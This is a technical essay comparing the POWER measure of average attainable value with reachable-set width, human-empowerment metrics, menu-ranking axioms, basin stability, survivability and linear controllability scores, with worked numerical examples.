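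h(y) = max over x in K of y · x

If K is the option set of a state and h is the support function of K, then h(r) is the state's optimal value under the reward function r. The state's average optimal value is E[h(r)], the average of h over reward functions. POWER is the same average after the usual subtraction and rescaling of the option set.

This gives an exact condition for when one state is at least as good as another under every reward function. For closed, bounded and convex sets, one set lies inside another exactly when its support function is nowhere larger. An option set consists of separate points, but policies that choose at random fill in the space between them without raising the maximum. So state s is at least as good as state s′ under every reward function exactly when the filled-in option set of s contains that of s′, after the same subtraction and rescaling. If neither set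 contains the other, each state is better for some reward functions, and which has higher POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions.

Adding actions does not always enlarge the reachable set. Haddad and Halder (2021), in *The Curious Case of Integrator Reach Sets, Part I*, give the example of a system whose inputs can only be −1 or 1. Allowing every value in between would leave its reachable set unchanged, because switching rapidly between −1 and 1 has the same effect as an intermediate input.

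The width of a set in a direction u is h(u) + h(−u), the distance between two parallel lines or planes that just enclose the set and are perpendicular to u. Its average over all directions is the mean width. To see how this relates to average attainable value, suppose the reward vector is equally likely to point in any direction and that its length is independent of its direction. Then h(r) equals the length of r times h(u), where u is the direction of r. Since u and −u are equally likely, the average of h(u) is also the average of half the width. Therefore

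E[h(r)] = (average length of r) · (mean width) / 2

Volume doesn't enter this formula at all.

Uniform rewards between 0 and 1 do not quite meet the assumption. First, they aren't centred on zero. Subtracting 1/2 from every state's reward corrects this and lowers the value of every option by exactly 1/2, because the entries of each option in the rescaled set add up to 1. Second, the possible reward vectors fill a cube instead of a ball, so some directions are more common than others. POWER is then 1/2 plus half of a weighted average width.

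For R, the option set is a line segment between two points. Its width for a given reward function is the difference between the rewards of R and R′, which averages 1/3, so POWER is 1/2 + 1/6. The segment for L is shorter by a factor of 1 + γ, so the amount it adds to 1/2 is smaller by the same factor. In the example with two coin tosses, each option is halfway between two terminal states, so the two options are 1 apart instead of 1.41. Extra options have diminishing returns for a similar reason. Each new terminal state adds a corner at the same distance from all the others, so the set gets more corners without getting longer.

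### A thin rectangle and a square

The difference between width and volume is easiest to see in the plane. Suppose an agent can move to any point in a flat region. Each goal is to get as far as possible in some direction, and all directions are equally likely. The reward is linear in the agent's position and rises by 1 per unit of distance in the goal's direction.

The width of an a × b rectangle in a direction at angle θ to its first side is a·|cos θ| + b·|sin θ|. Both |cos θ| and |sin θ| average 2/π over all angles, so the mean width is 2(a + b)/π.

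| Region | Area | Mean width | Average attainable value, from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 square | 1 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| 3 × 0.1 rectangle | 0.3 | 1.97 | 0.99 |

The rectangle has less than a third of the square's area, but an agent that can move anywhere in it does 55% better on average. When both regions are centred on the same point, the rectangle is better for about 73% of directions. The square is better for the rest, which are the directions closest to parallel with the rectangle's short side.

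The same reversal can occur in a real control problem. Haddad and Halder study the double integrator, a standard model of an object moving along a line, such as a cart on a smooth track. The input is the object's acceleration, which can be anything between −μ and μ. The reachable set at time t contains every combination of position and velocity the cart could have at that time. They show that its area is 2μ²t³/3 and give a formula for its width in each direction. Averaging that formula over directions gives a mean width of (4μ/π) times the integral of √(1 + s²) from 0 to t.

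With μ = 5 and t = 4, the area is 1,067 and the mean width is 59. Doubling the maximum acceleration raises the area to 4,267 and the mean width to 118. Allowing 6 seconds instead of 4 raises the area to 3,600 and the mean width to 124. The stronger motor gives the larger area, but the extra time gives the larger mean width, so it is better on average if the rewards are linear in position and velocity and have no preferred direction.

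This last condition is hard to justify for the cart, because one axis measures distance and the other measures speed, so whether all directions count equally depends on the units. Even in the plane, if we measure distance parallel to the rectangle's short side in units a tenth as long, the square becomes a 1 × 10 region and the rectangle becomes a 3 × 1 region. Their mean widths are then 7.0 and 2.5, so the order reverses. Their areas are 10 and 3, in the same ratio as before. Volume has the advantage that changing units never changes which of two sets is larger. To use mean width, we have to decide how much each kind of change matters, which is part of choosing a reward distribution.

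Area can also be the right measure for a different type of reward. Suppose we divide both regions into cells of 0.1 × 0.1 and give each cell an independent uniform reward. The square has 100 cells and the rectangle has 30. If we ignore the journey, their average attainable values are 100/101 = 0.990 and 30/31 = 0.968, so the square is now ahead. An agent benefits from having many places to choose from when rewards in neighbouring places are unrelated, and from being able to go far when rewards change steadily across space. Real goals probably lie between these cases, so we can't use area or mean width as a proxy for POWER without some knowledge of how rewards vary across states.

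### A measure that counts goals by their probability

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that lies between a count and an average over reward functions. They want an AI system to use it for judging how much power people have in a given situation. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. If V(s, g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g from state s, the person's power is

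W(s) = log₂ Σ over g of V(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a goal that the person achieves half of the time counts less than half as much as one they always achieve. If the person can choose any of k goals and achieve it with certainty, the sum is k and the measure is log₂ k. If each state is also a single goal, the measure is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

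The authors explain the exponent by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The certain outcomes contribute 2 to the sum. The coin tosses make four outcomes possible, each with probability 1/2 if the person picks the coin that can produce it, so they contribute 4 × (1/2)^ζ. This equals 2 at ζ = 1 and 1 at ζ = 2, the value the authors recommend. The table compares this with POWER, assuming terminal states, uniform rewards, a person who always picks the best action, and one goal per terminal state.

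| Situation | Possible states | Certain states | POWER | W with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss, no choice | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| One certain outcome | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choice of two coin tosses | 4 | 0 | 0.617 | 0 |
| Choice of two certain outcomes | 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Choice of four certain outcomes | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 |

The two measures treat uncertainty differently. POWER is the same for a coin toss without a choice as for one certain outcome, because the expected reward is 1/2 in both cases, while W is lower for the coin toss. If the person can choose between two coins, POWER is higher than for a single certain outcome, but W with ζ = 2 is the same. W also has no upper limit. Doubling the number of certain outcomes always adds 1 to W, whereas the POWER of k options approaches 1 and barely changes once k is large.

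The probabilities depend on what the person is likely to do as well as what is physically possible. The AI system's model of the person includes habits, social norms and limited foresight, so a state the person could reach only by a plan they would never think of adds little to W, even though it belongs to the reachable set.

In the successor paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from a list of axioms. They replace V with a discounted probability of reaching the goal, which equals 1 if the person is already there. The rest of the argument goes in four steps:

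- The measure treats all goals alike, rises whenever any goal becomes easier to attain, compares two states without regard to goals that are equally attainable in both, and ignores additional goals that are out of reach. These conditions force it to be an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal.
- Making a likely goal more likely at the expense of an unlikely one increases power. The terms of the sum must therefore grow faster than in proportion to the probability.
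- If the same delay discounts all goals equally in two states, their order stays the same. The terms must then be powers with an exponent above 1.
- Power adds up across situations that have nothing to do with each other, which makes the outer function a logarithm.

The condition about unreachable goals distinguishes this measure from the fraction of states reachable. Adding a hundred unreachable states to the model lowers the fraction but doesn't change the sum over goals. Both measures can still change with the model's level of detail. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham advise against treating each terminal state as a separate goal in complex environments, because the resulting set of goals would cause problems when someone refines the model. For example, splitting one outcome into two that differ only in whether a lamp is on adds a goal without giving the person much more power in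 any ordinary sense.

The 2026 paper describes its goal-attainment probability as a hybrid of attainable utility and reachability. The reachability part comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), who introduced relative reachability, a penalty for actions that make states harder to reach, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. For each state, they compare its current reachability with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. They then average the losses over all states, without letting gains offset them.

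If doing nothing means staying put, undiscounted relative reachability gives every step to the right on the chain the same penalty of 1/5, because each step makes exactly one state unreachable. The loss of POWER in the limit γ → 1 grows along the chain, from 0.033 for the step from state 1 to state 2 to 0.167 for the step from state 4 to state 5. A penalty based on POWER would therefore be five times as high for losing the last alternative as for losing the first, whereas relative reachability penalizes both equally.

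Turner's attainable utility preservation is a penalty based on attainable value. It applies to any change in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Unlike relative reachability, it therefore discourages the agent from gaining power as well as from losing it.

### Axioms for ranking sets of options

Economists have also studied how to rank sets of options without knowing which option a person will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. He assumes the person can rank all menus consistently and never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. He also assumes that if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first makes no difference either.

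Kreps proves that such a person ranks menus as if by the formula

value of menu A = Σ over possible tastes j of max over x in A of U(x, j)

where U(x, j) is how much the person would like item x under taste j. This is the form of average optimal value, with visit distributions as the items and reward functions as the tastes. Kreps's theorem therefore supports the POWER side of the comparison. It gives a reason to take the best option for each goal and then add up the results. It doesn't determine which tastes to include or how much weight to give them, so an analyst still has to choose a reward distribution.

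Counting is a special case of the same formula. If there is one taste for each item, with U equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, the value of a menu is the number of items on it. These tastes correspond to the single-state goals for which the average attainable value equals the fraction of states reachable.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, support counting the available options. They prove that ranking menus by number of items is the only ranking that satisfies three axioms: all menus with a single item offer the same freedom, two items offer more freedom than one of them alone, and adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

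Their example shows why the last axiom is doubtful. By the first axiom, a person who can travel only by train has as much freedom as one who can travel only in a red car. If both can now also travel in a blue car, the first person seems to have more freedom than the second, whose two cars differ only in colour. But each has two options, so counting options ranks them as equally free.

Average attainable value can account for the difference. Suppose the two cars always have the same reward, the train's reward is independent of theirs, and both rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each single option is worth 1/2 on average. A choice between the red and blue cars is also worth 1/2, while a choice between the train and the blue car is worth 2/3. If all three rewards were independent, each pair would be worth 2/3, and counting options would rank the sets correctly. For counting to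 work in general, an analyst would first have to merge options that are good or bad for the same goals, which requires the same knowledge of goals as POWER.

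## Comparing average attainable value with basin size

The size of the reachable set is the number of targets that can be reached from one start, while basin size is the number of starts that lead to one target. For goals of the form "be in state g", both can be read from a single table of starts and targets. The argument and its numbers follow from the definitions rather than from a source.

### Rows and columns of one table

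Give the table one row for each starting state s and one column for each target g. The entry is 1 if the agent can get from s to g, and 0 if it can't. Moves are deterministic, and the agent can stay in every state. For the five-state chain this gives:

| Start | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
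| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Column sum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

A row sum is the size of one state's reachable set. Dividing it by the number of states gives the POWER found earlier for equally likely single-state goals as γ approaches 1.

A column sum is the number of starts from which the agent can reach a given target g. It is also the size of the largest basin that any policy can give g. A policy achieves this size if it takes the first step of a shortest path to g from every state that has a path, and stays at g once there. Each step shortens the remaining distance by one, so the agent reaches g from all of these states. No policy can add other states to the basin, because they have no path to g.

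Both sets of sums add up the same 15 entries, so their averages are equal. On the chain, the average POWER for single-state goals is 0.6, and so is the average share of the chain that a target's largest basin covers. The averages also agree if some starts and some goals are more likely than others, provided that both use the same weights for starts and the same weights for goals. But the two sums can differ for an individual state. The chain's row sums are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and its column sums are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the state with the largest basin has the fewest options.

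The same reversal occurs whenever the agent can get from s to s′ but not back. From s, the agent can reach every state it can reach from s′, by going through s′, plus s itself. The row sum of s is therefore at least 1 higher than that of s′. Likewise, every state with a path to s also has a path to s′, and s′ can be reached from itself, so the column sum of s′ is at least 1 higher than that of s. Ranking states by their largest possible basin instead of POWER would put every such pair in the wrong order.

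When neither of two states can reach the other, the measures may agree or disagree. If we add a sixth state to the chain, cut off from the rest, in which the agent can only stay, its row sum and column sum are both 1. State 3 scores 3 on both, so the state with the larger basin also has more options. In general, then, a large basin is not evidence of either low or high POWER.

### Reversible moves and discounting

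If the agent can return from every state it can reach, the table is symmetric and each row sum equals the corresponding column sum. The states then form groups in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and each state's row and column sums both equal the size of its group. With one group of three states and one of two, both sets of sums are 3, 3, 3, 2, 2. If the agent can move left as well as right on the chain, all ten sums are 5.

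The measures agree here only because neither separates states in the same group. Turner and colleagues prove a related result for any bounded reward distribution. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, that is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The difference is small because a patient agent loses little by stepping to the other state first.

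To include the time a journey takes, replace each 1 in the table with γᵈ, where d is the number of steps from s to g. The row sum R of a state is then its optimal value, multiplied by 1 − γ and added up over the single-state goals. POWER leaves out the reward at time zero, which turns R into

POWER = (1 + (R − 1)/γ) / n

where n is the number of states. State 1 of the original chain has R = 4.095 at γ = 0.9, which gives the 0.888 found earlier for these goals. Because POWER rises with R, ranking states by either gives the same order. The discounted column sum has a simple meaning too. If some outside event stops the system with probability 1 − γ at each step, γᵈ is the chance of arriving first, and the column sum is the expected number of starts that arrive.

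On the two-way chain at γ = 0.9, both sums are 4.10, 4.34, 4.42, 4.34 and 4.10, so the middle state has the most options and the largest discounted basin. This agreement depends on the way back being as short as the way there. Suppose that the agent can again move only to the right, but can also jump from any of states 2 to 5 straight back to state 1. Every state is still reachable from every other, and without discounting all the sums are 5. With discounting they differ:

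| State | Discounted row sum (options) | Discounted column sum (largest basin) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.10 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 4.34 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 4.34 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 4.10 |

State 1 is quick to return to, but distant states take a long time to reach from it. State 1 has the largest discounted basin and ties for the fewest discounted options.

### One fixed policy or the best policy for each goal

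Each column sum is the size of the largest basin that target could have. A system follows one policy, and its basins are usually smaller. Under "stop at 3", the basins of states 1 to 5 have sizes 0, 0, 3, 1 and 1. Under "always move right", they have sizes 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The sizes add up to 5 in both cases because each start leads to exactly one resting place. The largest possible basins add up to 15, and no single policy produces them all.

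If all 16 policies on the chain are equally likely, the average basin sizes are:

| State | Largest basin | Average basin over the 16 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.938 |

State 5 stands out because every policy stays there, whereas only half of the policies stay at any given one of the other states.

If the policy is fixed, each row of the table contains a single 1, so every row sum is 1 and the rows no longer distinguish states. This is the earlier result that all states of a closed system have the same POWER, applied to single-state goals. Because POWER uses the best policy for each goal, two agents that have the same available moves but follow different policies have the same POWER in each state, although their basins may have nothing in common.

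Pairing rows with columns also depends on having one goal per state. Suppose that a goal can be any non-empty set of states, and that the agent succeeds if it settles in one of them. The chain then has 31 goals, so the table has five rows and 31 columns. The numbers of goals achievable from states 1 to 5 are 31, 30, 28, 24 and 16. A column sum belongs to a goal such as "state 2 or state 4", which the agent can achieve from four starts. With reward functions in general, a column average measures how easy a goal is to pursue across all starts, but the columns no longer correspond to states, so we can't compare a state's column average with its POWER.

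### What basin stability was built to measure

Scientists who measure basins mostly want to know whether a system will recover. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) introduced basin stability in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* because the usual test of stability covers only the immediate neighbourhood of a resting state. That test uses a linear approximation of the dynamics to measure how fast a small displacement shrinks. For a marble on a curved track immersed in honey, this corresponds to measuring the curvature at the bottom of the dip, which doesn't show how far away the next hump is.

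In their model of the Amazon rainforest, the forest can become less likely to recover from a random disturbance even though it recovers from small losses as fast as before. Forest cover C grows at the rate r(1 − C)C − xC above a critical level and shrinks at the rate xC below it, where r governs growth and x is the death rate. The two stable states are a forest with C = 1 − x/r and a savanna with C = 0. With r = 1 and x = 0.5, the forest covers half of the area. If a drier climate raises the critical level from 0.1 to 0.4, the forest still recovers from a small loss of trees at the same rate, because that rate depends only on x − r, which is still −0.5. But if a disturbance is equally likely to leave any cover between 0 and 1, the probability that the forest recovers, called its basin stability, falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

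In general, basin size is the share of a chosen region of states that lies in the basin, weighted if some perturbations are more likely than others. In the table, it is the average of one column under a fixed policy, weighted by how likely each start is. POWER for single-state goals is the average along one row, weighted by how likely each goal is. Both therefore require the analyst to supply a probability distribution, over starting states for basin size and over goals for POWER.

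To compare how POWER and basin stability respond to the same change, suppose that an agent in the forest model can clear all the trees once, at a time of its choosing, and that the forest and the savanna have independent uniform rewards. In the limit γ → 1, the forest has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can end up in either state, and the savanna has a POWER of 1/2. Basin stability falls as the critical level rises towards 0.5, beyond which the forest state ceases to exist and the agent no longer has a choice. POWER stays constant up to that point and does not reflect the approaching loss, because only the agent disturbs the forest in this model.

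Menck and colleagues also applied their measure to networks of 100 chaotic oscillators, to study what makes a synchronised state hard to disrupt. They rewired the links step by step, from a regular ring to a random network. As the network became more random, synchronisation improved by the linear test, but its basin stability fell roughly exponentially. Real brains and power grids have layouts between these extremes, which Menck and colleagues conjecture are a compromise between the two kinds of stability. Their analysis concerns keeping one desired state and doesn't consider how many other states the network could be steered into.

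Some studies use basin volume to estimate where a system is likely to end up. Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues (2020), in *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model*, simulated five interacting parts of the climate system, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest. When warming exceeds 4 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, the states in which four or five of these parts have tipped have the largest basin volume. They call this outcome highly undesired. The large basin makes the outcome likely in the model, but doesn't affect what people could still do afterwards.

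Basin stability also depends on how the analyst describes the states. Krakovská and colleagues note that it changes under a change of coordinates unless the distribution of perturbations is converted as well. In the forest example with a critical level of 0.4, an analyst who recorded C² and treated all its values as equally likely would calculate a basin stability of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 instead of 0.6. The results differ for the same forest because the analyst has assumed a different distribution of perturbations.

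### Large basins that small noise can empty

Basin volume is an imperfect guide even to robustness, the property it is meant to capture. Kaneko's *On the Strength of Attractors in a High-dimensional System* studies a set of identical elements that each follow the rule f(x) = 1 − ax² and are pulled weakly toward their average. Over time, some elements form clusters that move in step, and Kaneko classifies the attractors by the sizes of these clusters.

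He then measured each attractor in two ways. For the basin volume, he drew 10,000 random starting points and recorded where they ended up. For the strength, he let the system settle, shifted every element once by a random amount of up to σ/2 in either direction, and checked whether the system returned to the same attractor. The strength is the smallest σ at which it sometimes fails to return. With ten elements and a = 1.64, the results include these:

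| Cluster sizes | Share of starting points | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and seven single elements | 42% | 0 |
| 2, 2 and six single elements | 29% | 0 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 15% | about 0.0012 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 6.3% | about 0.01 |

Among these four, a larger basin goes with lower strength. A strength of 0 means that even arbitrarily small shifts sometimes dislodge the system permanently. Each share covers many attractors with the same cluster sizes, because different elements can form the clusters. Kaneko's counting formula gives at least 120 attractors for the first row, 630 for the second, 6,300 for the third and 12,600 for the fourth. Dividing the shares by these numbers keeps the order and makes the differences much larger, so the result isn't an artefact of adding attractors together.

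At a = 1.661, 60% of starting points lead to one type of attractor, yet the system returns to it after only 72% of very small shifts. Kaneko explains that an attractor can stop attracting some nearby states while still attracting distant ones. Its basin can remain large because distant states make up most of the volume. Noise can even increase the share of starting points that end up at such fragile attractors.

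Menck and colleagues treat the probability of arriving at a state and the probability of returning to it as almost equivalent interpretations of basin volume. In Kaneko's system the two probabilities differ, because a random start is likely to lead to an attractor that a tiny push then disrupts. This is mainly a problem for volumes measured over a large region. Kaneko's return rate is itself a basin stability, with perturbations confined to a small box around the attractor. An analyst who knows that real disturbances are small can therefore detect the fragility by restricting perturbations in the same way.

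The shape of a basin can mislead in the same way even without chaotic dynamics. Krakovská and colleagues describe a flower-shaped basin with seven petals around a resting point. In the direction φ, its edge is 1 + ε + cos 7φ from the resting point. With ε = 0.01, the basin's area is 4.78, equal to that of a circle of radius 1.23, but between the petals the edge is only 0.01 from the resting point. In one dimension, their equation x′ = x(x − 1/ε)(x + ε) has a resting point at 0 whose basin extends from −ε to 1/ε. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 widens the basin from 2 to 10.1 but reduces the distance to the nearest edge from 1 to 0.1.

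An alternative measure is the size of the weakest perturbation that can push the system out of the basin. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) proposes an algorithm for finding this perturbation's size and direction. For the flower, the size is 0.01. Yet a push of 0.02 in a random direction moves the system out of the basin only about 4.5% of the time, and a push of 0.5 does so about 33% of the time. The weakest perturbation matters if an opponent chooses the push or if a single failure would be disastrous, but a probability is more informative if pushes are random and failures are tolerable.

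### Trajectories that pass through dangerous states

Basin stability depends only on where trajectories end. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, object that a system can suffer irreparable damage on the way. In their example, a penguin skis down a mountain. From some starting points it goes over a cliff and slides the rest of the way to the goal on its back, which still counts as a success under basin stability.

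Their measure, survivability, requires the analyst to mark a region of acceptable states. It is the share of these states from which the system stays inside the region up to a given time. On the chain, suppose that state 4 is the only unacceptable state. Under "always move right", the basin of state 5 is the whole chain, so its basin stability is 1. Survivability is only 1/4, because state 5 is the only one of the four acceptable states from which the system avoids state 4. Under "stop at 3", survivability is 1, although state 3 has a basin stability of only 3/5.

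Hellmann and colleagues find a similar difference in a simple model of the Earth's carbon cycle. They mark states with almost no carbon on land as unacceptable, because civilisation would not survive them even if the vegetation later grew back. As people remove more carbon from the land, more trajectories pass through such states, and survivability falls. Basin stability stays constant up to a removal rate of about 0.35, because there is only one attractor and every trajectory ends there. At about 0.35 the number of attractors changes, and basin stability changes drastically while survivability hardly changes.

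In another of their models, sixteen neurons always end up firing in synchrony, an attractor to avoid because it represents an epileptic seizure. Basin stability is therefore the same however the neurons are connected. Survivability measures how likely the network is to stay out of synchrony until the next stimulus. This is unlikely when the neurons have very few or very many connections, and much more likely when they have an intermediate number.

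Other approaches keep the idea of a basin but add conditions on the path the system takes after a perturbation. Van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues (2016) generalise basin stability in this way in *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*. In a model of the carbon cycle, their version depends on how long the system takes to return.

POWER includes the rewards collected on the way to a destination, weighted according to the discount rate. Suppose that passing through state 4 gives a one-time reward of −100. On the way from state 1 to state 5, this lowers the agent's score by 8.1 at γ = 0.9, far more than the destination could add if rewards there are at most 1. At γ = 0.999, it lowers the score by only 0.1. For a patient agent, with γ close to 1, a brief disaster has almost no effect on POWER unless the model also makes its consequences last, for example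 by letting the agent die in state 4.

### Adding states to the description

Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires a basin larger than the target. One objection to using the ratio of their sizes as a measure of how strongly the system optimizes is that anyone can increase it at will by adding variables to the system's description. If the description of the chain also includes ten switches, each of which turns off after every step, the chain has 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 states. Under "always move right", all of them lead to the single state in which the agent is at 5 and every switch is off. The ratio rises from 5 to 5,120, although the agent behaves exactly as before.

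Flint's analysis partly answers this by starting from the physical configuration of the whole system, which excludes switches that exist only in the description. But real hardware can have the same effect. A computer that keeps setting 1,000 memory cells to zero has one target and a basin containing about 10³⁰¹ settings of those cells. It recovers from any change to them, but few people would call it a stronger optimizer than a robot that can build a house. Even if we required the simplest adequate description of a system, two observers might disagree about which description that is.

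The ten switches do not affect basin stability. If all states are equally likely after a perturbation, the basin of state 3 under "stop at 3" is still 3/5 of the total. Copying only some of the states does change basin stability. If the description distinguishes 100 versions of state 1, the basin contains 102 of 104 states, or 98%. The analyst can prevent this by assigning a probability to the physical event of being knocked back to state 1 and dividing that probability among the versions.

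With independent and identically distributed rewards, adding the switches doesn't change POWER either. The switches are always off from the first step onward, so they add starting states but no new states that the agent can reach. POWER also ignores the starting state's own reward, so each of the 1,024 versions of a state has the same POWER as the original.

Copies that last can change POWER, as the lamp in state 5 did. Replace state 5 with m terminal versions, and consider an agent in state 4 that can stay there or move on. With uniform rewards, the effect on its POWER depends on who chooses the version and whether goals distinguish between them:

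| What the m versions are like | POWER of state 4 | With m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses one, and their rewards are independent | (m + 1)/(m + 2) | 0.917 |
| The agent chooses one, and they share one reward | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| Chance chooses one, and their rewards are independent | 5/8 + 1/(24m) | 0.629 |

In the last case POWER falls, because the agent gets the average of many rewards, which is rarely much above 1/2. Under "always move right", the number of states that end up in some version of state 5 rises from 5 to m + 4 in all three cases. So duplication can inflate POWER as well as basin size, but only if the agent can choose among the copies and their rewards can differ.

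When both conditions hold, a few copies can reverse a comparison. Suppose one action leads to a single terminal state and another leads to a choice of four, giving POWER values of 1/2 and 4/5. If we split the single state into five versions that the agent can choose from, the first value rises to 5/6, which is higher than 4/5.

A more extreme change removes all differences in POWER. Each state now includes a record of every past action, and the agent has two buttons in state 5 that do the same thing. The agent therefore has two actions everywhere, no state occurs twice, and the number of possible futures doubles at every step from any starting point. With independent and identically distributed rewards, all states have the same POWER, even though the agent's position changes exactly as before. If the target is "position 5, whatever the record", the basin under "always move right" still includes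 every start.

*MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* quotes a critic named ofer, who concluded that POWER needs a well-chosen reward distribution because it otherwise depends on arbitrary choices in the model. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, replied in *MDPs are not subjective* that the agent's design and its environment determine how many states there are. He grants that if being caught by the red ghost in Pac-Man corresponded to five googolplex states that reward functions could tell apart, optimal policies would tend to get caught immediately. But he considers the claim that the game is encoded this way testable and false.

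This is a good reply for an artificial agent whose encoding of states we can inspect. It also implies that POWER describes an agent together with its encoding, so two agents in the same physical situation may have different POWER. Flint's tree and his ball in a valley have no encoding to look up, so whoever calculates POWER has to decide which physical differences should count as separate options.

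## Comparing average attainable value with controllability

Basin size and reachability each assign a number to every state, whereas controllability is a yes-or-no property of a whole system. For linear systems, control theorists have developed scores for how easily the inputs can steer the state, and one of them is close to average attainable value. The numbers in the examples below are calculated from the definitions unless the text cites a source.

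### The rank test and the Gramian

A linear system in discrete time has the form

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the state, and u(t) is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input enters. Take a cart on a smooth track, with position p and velocity v, whose input changes only the velocity:

p(t + 1) = p(t) + v(t)

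v(t + 1) = v(t) + u(t)

For the cart, B is the column (0, 1). One step later, the extra velocity has also moved the cart by one unit, so AB is (1, 1). By Kalman's rank test, a system is controllable exactly when the columns of [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] span all n dimensions. The columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) span the plane, so the cart is controllable even though no input acts on its position directly.

The test does not measure how hard the steering is. Nozari, Pasqualetti and Cortés (2016), in *Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control Scheduling*, give this as the reason why researchers introduced scores based on effort. The usual measure of effort is energy, the sum of the squared inputs. The scores are calculated from the controllability Gramian, which for K steps is

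W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aᴷ⁻¹B)(Aᴷ⁻¹B)ᵀ

where ᵀ turns columns into rows. If K is at least n, the Gramian has the same rank as Kalman's matrix, a fact that *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013) uses to connect the two. The system is therefore controllable exactly when W has an inverse.

The least energy needed to bring the system from the origin to a state x in K steps is xᵀW⁻¹x. For the cart and two steps, W has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Moving the cart by one unit and leaving it at rest takes an energy of 2, with a push of 1 followed by a push of −1. With an energy budget of 1, the cart can reach the states for which xᵀW⁻¹x ≤ 1. These form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in more dimensions, whose half-axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W, which are 1.62 and 0.62 for the cart.

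### Average attainable value for linear goals

Suppose that each goal is to be as far as possible in some direction ℓ after K steps, where ℓ is a vector of length 1 and the reward is ℓ · x(K). Let C be the matrix [B, AB, …, Aᴷ⁻¹B], and let u be the list of all inputs, starting with the last. From the origin, the final state is Cu, so the reward is ℓ · Cu, which equals (Cᵀℓ) · u. If the total energy is at most 1, the best choice is to point u along Cᵀℓ, and the reward is then the length of Cᵀℓ. Since CCᵀ = W,

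best reward for goal ℓ = √(ℓᵀWℓ)

The average attainable value is the average of this quantity over all directions ℓ. It is half the mean width of the ellipsoid, and in two dimensions it equals the ellipse's perimeter divided by 2π.

The next table compares three systems with two state variables. Here diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last column gives the average energy needed to reach a target at distance 1 in a random direction.

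| Gramian W | Half-axes | Average attainable value | Determinant | Trace | Smallest eigenvalue | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| diag(9, 0.01) | 3 and 0.1 | 1.91 | 0.09 | 9.01 | 0.01 | 50 |
| diag(9, 0) | 3 and 0 | 1.91 | 0 | 9 | 0 | infinite |

With diag(9, 0), no input moves the second state variable, so the system is uncontrollable. The best reward for a goal at angle θ to the first axis is 3|cos θ|, which averages 6/π ≈ 1.910. Giving the agent slight control over the second variable, as in diag(9, 0.01), makes the system controllable but raises the average only to 1.914. Both averages are far higher than the average for diag(1, 1), where the agent can steer equally well in every direction.

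So a system can have a high average attainable value without being controllable. Controllability also doesn't guarantee a high average attainable value, because diag(0.0001, 0.0001) is controllable and its average is only 0.01.

### Choosing among the Gramian scores

*Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement* lists several ways to reduce the Gramian to a single number, including its determinant, its trace and its smallest eigenvalue. Each of these numbers corresponds to a different question about an agent's goals.

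*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) describes the determinant as proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid of states reachable with unit energy. The volume is actually proportional to the square root of the determinant, but the ranking is the same. *Analytical Expression and Deconstruction of the Volume of the Controllability Ellipsoid* (2020) reports that researchers have used both this volume and the ellipsoid's smallest radius as objectives when designing systems. Volume has the same weakness here as it had for the thin rectangle. The cart and diag(1, 1) both have a determinant of 1, but their average attainable values are 1.17 and 1.

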